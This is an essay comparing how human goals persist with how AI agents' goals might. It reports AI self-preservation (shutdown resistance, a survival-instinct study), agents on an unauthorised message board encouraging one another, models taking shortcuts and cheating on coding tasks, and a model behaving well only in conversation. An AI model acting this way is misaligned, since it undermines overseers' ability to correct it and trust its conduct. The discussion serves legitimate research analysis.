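Fung, Carstensen and Lutz, in *Influence of time on social preferences*, found that older people's preference for familiar company disappeared when they imagined a much longer future. They also studied a real ending, Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before it, younger people did too, and a year afterwards, once again only older people did.

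Ageing can't easily explain the pattern in Hong Kong, which appeared and reversed within two years, though other events in the city could have contributed. *Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Carstensen, 2021) applies the idea to other endings, such as severe illness.

The experimental and survey evidence is mixed. *Contrasting the effects of mortality salience and future time* (2019) randomly assigned 438 people to six conditions, some of which prompted them to think about having limited time. After these prompts, older adults gave more to people who were emotionally close to them and shared their outlook, but younger adults did not. In several surveys, people who saw more time ahead of them reported better well-being, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Carstensen's group suspects that the usual questionnaire partly measures optimism. *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*,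 a review of research on employees, found that those who saw a more open future at work had stronger motives to grow, but results on their concern for the next generation were less consistent.

The experiments give good evidence that a shorter future changes some choices, but choosing whom to spend half an hour with is a much smaller decision than giving up a career. If the effect extends to larger goals, a limited life makes people's goals fit together better but makes some of them less persistent. For example, a woman of seventy-five may drop the committee she never liked and see more of her sister, leaving her with simpler goals that differ from the ones she had at forty.

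An AI agent may have a deadline or a limit on how much text it can use, but it has nothing like a lifespan. It doesn't have to choose one project for its only life, which makes a unified set of goals less likely. It also won't turn away from distant goals as old age approaches, which would help an existing long-term goal last.

An agent could still have a reason to protect its own future. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Omohundro's 2008 argument that a rational agent with almost any goal will try to survive, because surviving makes it more likely to achieve that goal. On this argument, an agent can seek to preserve itself without fearing death. Researchers have reported an agent resisting shutdown, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that it may only have been following conflicting instructions.

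*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they could run out of energy and die. In one test, they had to cross a lethal poison zone to reach a treasure. GPT-4o often turned back and completed the task only a third of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 always completed it. The results are weaker evidence of genuine survival instincts than the paper claims, because characters in stories also avoid poison, and a model could copy their caution without caring whether it survives. The differences between models also suggest that AI agents don't automatically have such an instinct.

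### People who remember a promise

When the student was sixteen, she told her aunt that she would become a doctor. Her aunt has asked about it every New Year since. The bargain that Ainslie describes depends on the student's own record of keeping her rules, and she can revise that record in her own favour more easily than she can change what her aunt remembers.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose work is summarised in *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), describes two large steps in how children come to share goals with other people. At about nine months, a child becomes able to understand that she and a partner are working towards the same goal. At about three years, children begin to grasp norms, or how "we" do things as a group. They can therefore begin to hold other people to a standard, as well as have one imposed on them.

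Keeping one's word also benefits the person who does it. People depend on one another to survive, and a good reputation attracts future partners. This gives someone a reason to keep a promise even after losing interest in it, provided that the people who heard it will meet her again.

The evidence that this sustains goals for decades is mostly indirect. Tomasello's account concerns what small children understand, and the argument from reputation explains why people cooperate, which they can do without a life plan. A stronger test would take people with similar ambitions, randomly assign some to tell their families and others not to, and follow both groups. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to announce a plan may already be surer of it.

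An agent usually has nobody like the aunt. A user may not remember what the agent agreed to do last month, and the agent won't either without stored notes. Developers can often save a complete transcript, which is better than memory, but it sustains a goal only if somebody uses it to hold the agent to what it agreed to do. The student also minds disappointing her aunt, while an agent might not mind disappointing a user unless training has given it some tendency to keep commitments.

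Of the four conditions, the lack of this one most clearly makes steady goals less likely. But agents can supply it for one another, as those on the unauthorised message board did during the Hugging Face attack.

Other people also limit what someone will pursue. If the student began stealing exam papers, her aunt would probably object, but friends who were also stealing them might encourage her. The agents on the message board resembled the friends. A group's effect on an agent's goals depends on who is in it, so agents that work only with copies of themselves may get encouragement without objections.

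### One set of weights, many copies

The student's brain changes with every lecture and every shift at the care home, whereas a deployed model's weights usually stay the same while it works. What the model learns on Thursday can affect what it does on Friday only if that information is in its input or in a file.

In continual learning, the model itself keeps changing with experience. Agents in 2026 research still commonly get their past from stored text, though, such as the identity files that Zhao and Zhao used. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it an artificial life history to consult. Language models expand a short description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York, into summaries of whole periods, recurring events and a few detailed episodes. The software then retrieves the memories that seem relevant to each situation.

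They give practical reasons for not changing the weights. Training a model separately for each character is expensive, outsiders can't do it with closed models, and it is impractical when the character changes often.

The artificial memories made models better at playing a character. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 4.61 with them, against 4.35 with the best of five other methods. The gain for a Gemini model was smaller, from 4.62 to 4.71. Both models were worse at avoiding toxic language than with some of the other methods. The benchmark measures how convincingly a model plays someone, so it doesn't show that a model with a richer past sticks to a goal longer.

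Continual learning can strengthen a person's goal. As the student gets better at medicine, she may enjoy it more and have more friends who are doctors. Continual learning can also end a goal, since experience can change people's minds. An AI agent that kept learning could lose its goals too, because new training can overwrite what a network learned before. A few contrary examples were enough to turn the ship-dispatching model towards profit, and an agent that learned from every job could lose a good or bad value as quickly.

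Fixed weights make a model's tendencies, but not its projects, steadier than a person's, at least until its developers train a new version. Projects are different because they depend on the agent knowing what it has already done.

Many copies of a model can show a consistent preference as a group even when each copy looks erratic. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 55% of the tasks where one is available. Someone watching a single copy do ten such tasks could easily miss the preference. But if 10,000 copies each do one such task and choose independently, about 5,500 will take the shortcut, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 100. The copies don't need a shared plan or any knowledge of one another for this to happen.

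If a model's weights favoured a proxy for the intended goal, every copy would favour it from release. A person can't be in 10,000 places at once, so nobody's minor weakness has this effect. However, the developers could correct every copy with a single update, and no parent can correct a child that way.

### A character before any rewards

Children want things long before they can talk. Kovač and colleagues describe the psychologist Jerome Bruner's view that children learn to refer to things, make requests and eventually use language in familiar routines with adults, where these abilities get them something, as when a child asks for juice. The adult helps less and expects more as the child improves.

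A language model learns the word from text, along with adults' plans, excuses and life stories, before any reward training. Tang and Guo's method similarly reverses the human order, starting with a fully formed person and then writing a childhood that could have produced her.

The contrast with children is only partial, because people talk to babies from birth and a baby's culture affects how her family meets her needs. But the baby's drives are there first, and the culture has to work with them.

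Rigoli's theory of how people choose a purpose can make the difference more precise. In this theory, the choice depends on how attractive each purpose seemed beforehand and how much reward it would bring. The table uses Rigoli's figures for how often each purpose would bring Alexander the Great reward on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square. It treats the three settings as equally common, and its starting probabilities are invented.

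| Purpose | Average chance of reward | Result if all three start equal | Result if philosophy starts at 80% and the others at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.73 | 50% | 18% |
| Philosophy | 0.37 | 25% | 73% |
| Luxury | 0.37 | 25% | 9% |

An Alexander with no prior leaning chooses conquest because it brings the highest reward, but one who grew up reading philosophers' books chooses philosophy for half the reward. Pretraining may act like those books. On this argument, a model doesn't have to build an order out of competing drives, because it gets one from the people whose writing it learned to predict. The assistant's patience and honesty would go together because they go together in people and in the characters people have written about.

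The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues fit this, since in both, a whole way of behaving seems to have come from pretraining text.

But the theory no longer describes an AI model well once reward training begins. In Rigoli's basic model, reward helps to select a purpose, and that purpose then governs behavior in every situation. Reinforcement learning has no step for selecting a purpose. It strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score, whether or not that behavior suits the character. An agent could therefore keep expressing its borrowed philosophy in conversation while learning to act against it in situations where doing so was rewarded.

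This reply has fairly strong support. Character training didn't stop one model from cheating on coding tasks, and further training made MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behave well only in conversation. So a borrowed character may govern what a model says to users much more than what it does to earn a score.

People also have urges that their character doesn't control. A man might avoid bars for weeks and then binge, but he wakes up the next morning as the same person, hungover and with a broken resolution, so he has some reason to reconcile the two sides of himself. A model may never have to resolve a contradiction between its coding habits and its conversational manners. The contradiction can last as long as the weights do, and the habits need not combine into a larger goal.

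Researchers could test how much a model's borrowed character affects its behavior by pretraining two versions, one with many stories about honest AI systems, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning on tasks that reward cheating. If the character governs what the model learns from reward, the version with the stories should take longer to learn to cheat and, once it has learned, should cheat less on new kinds of task. If the two versions end up cheating equally often but describe their values differently, the character mostly affects how the model talks about itself.
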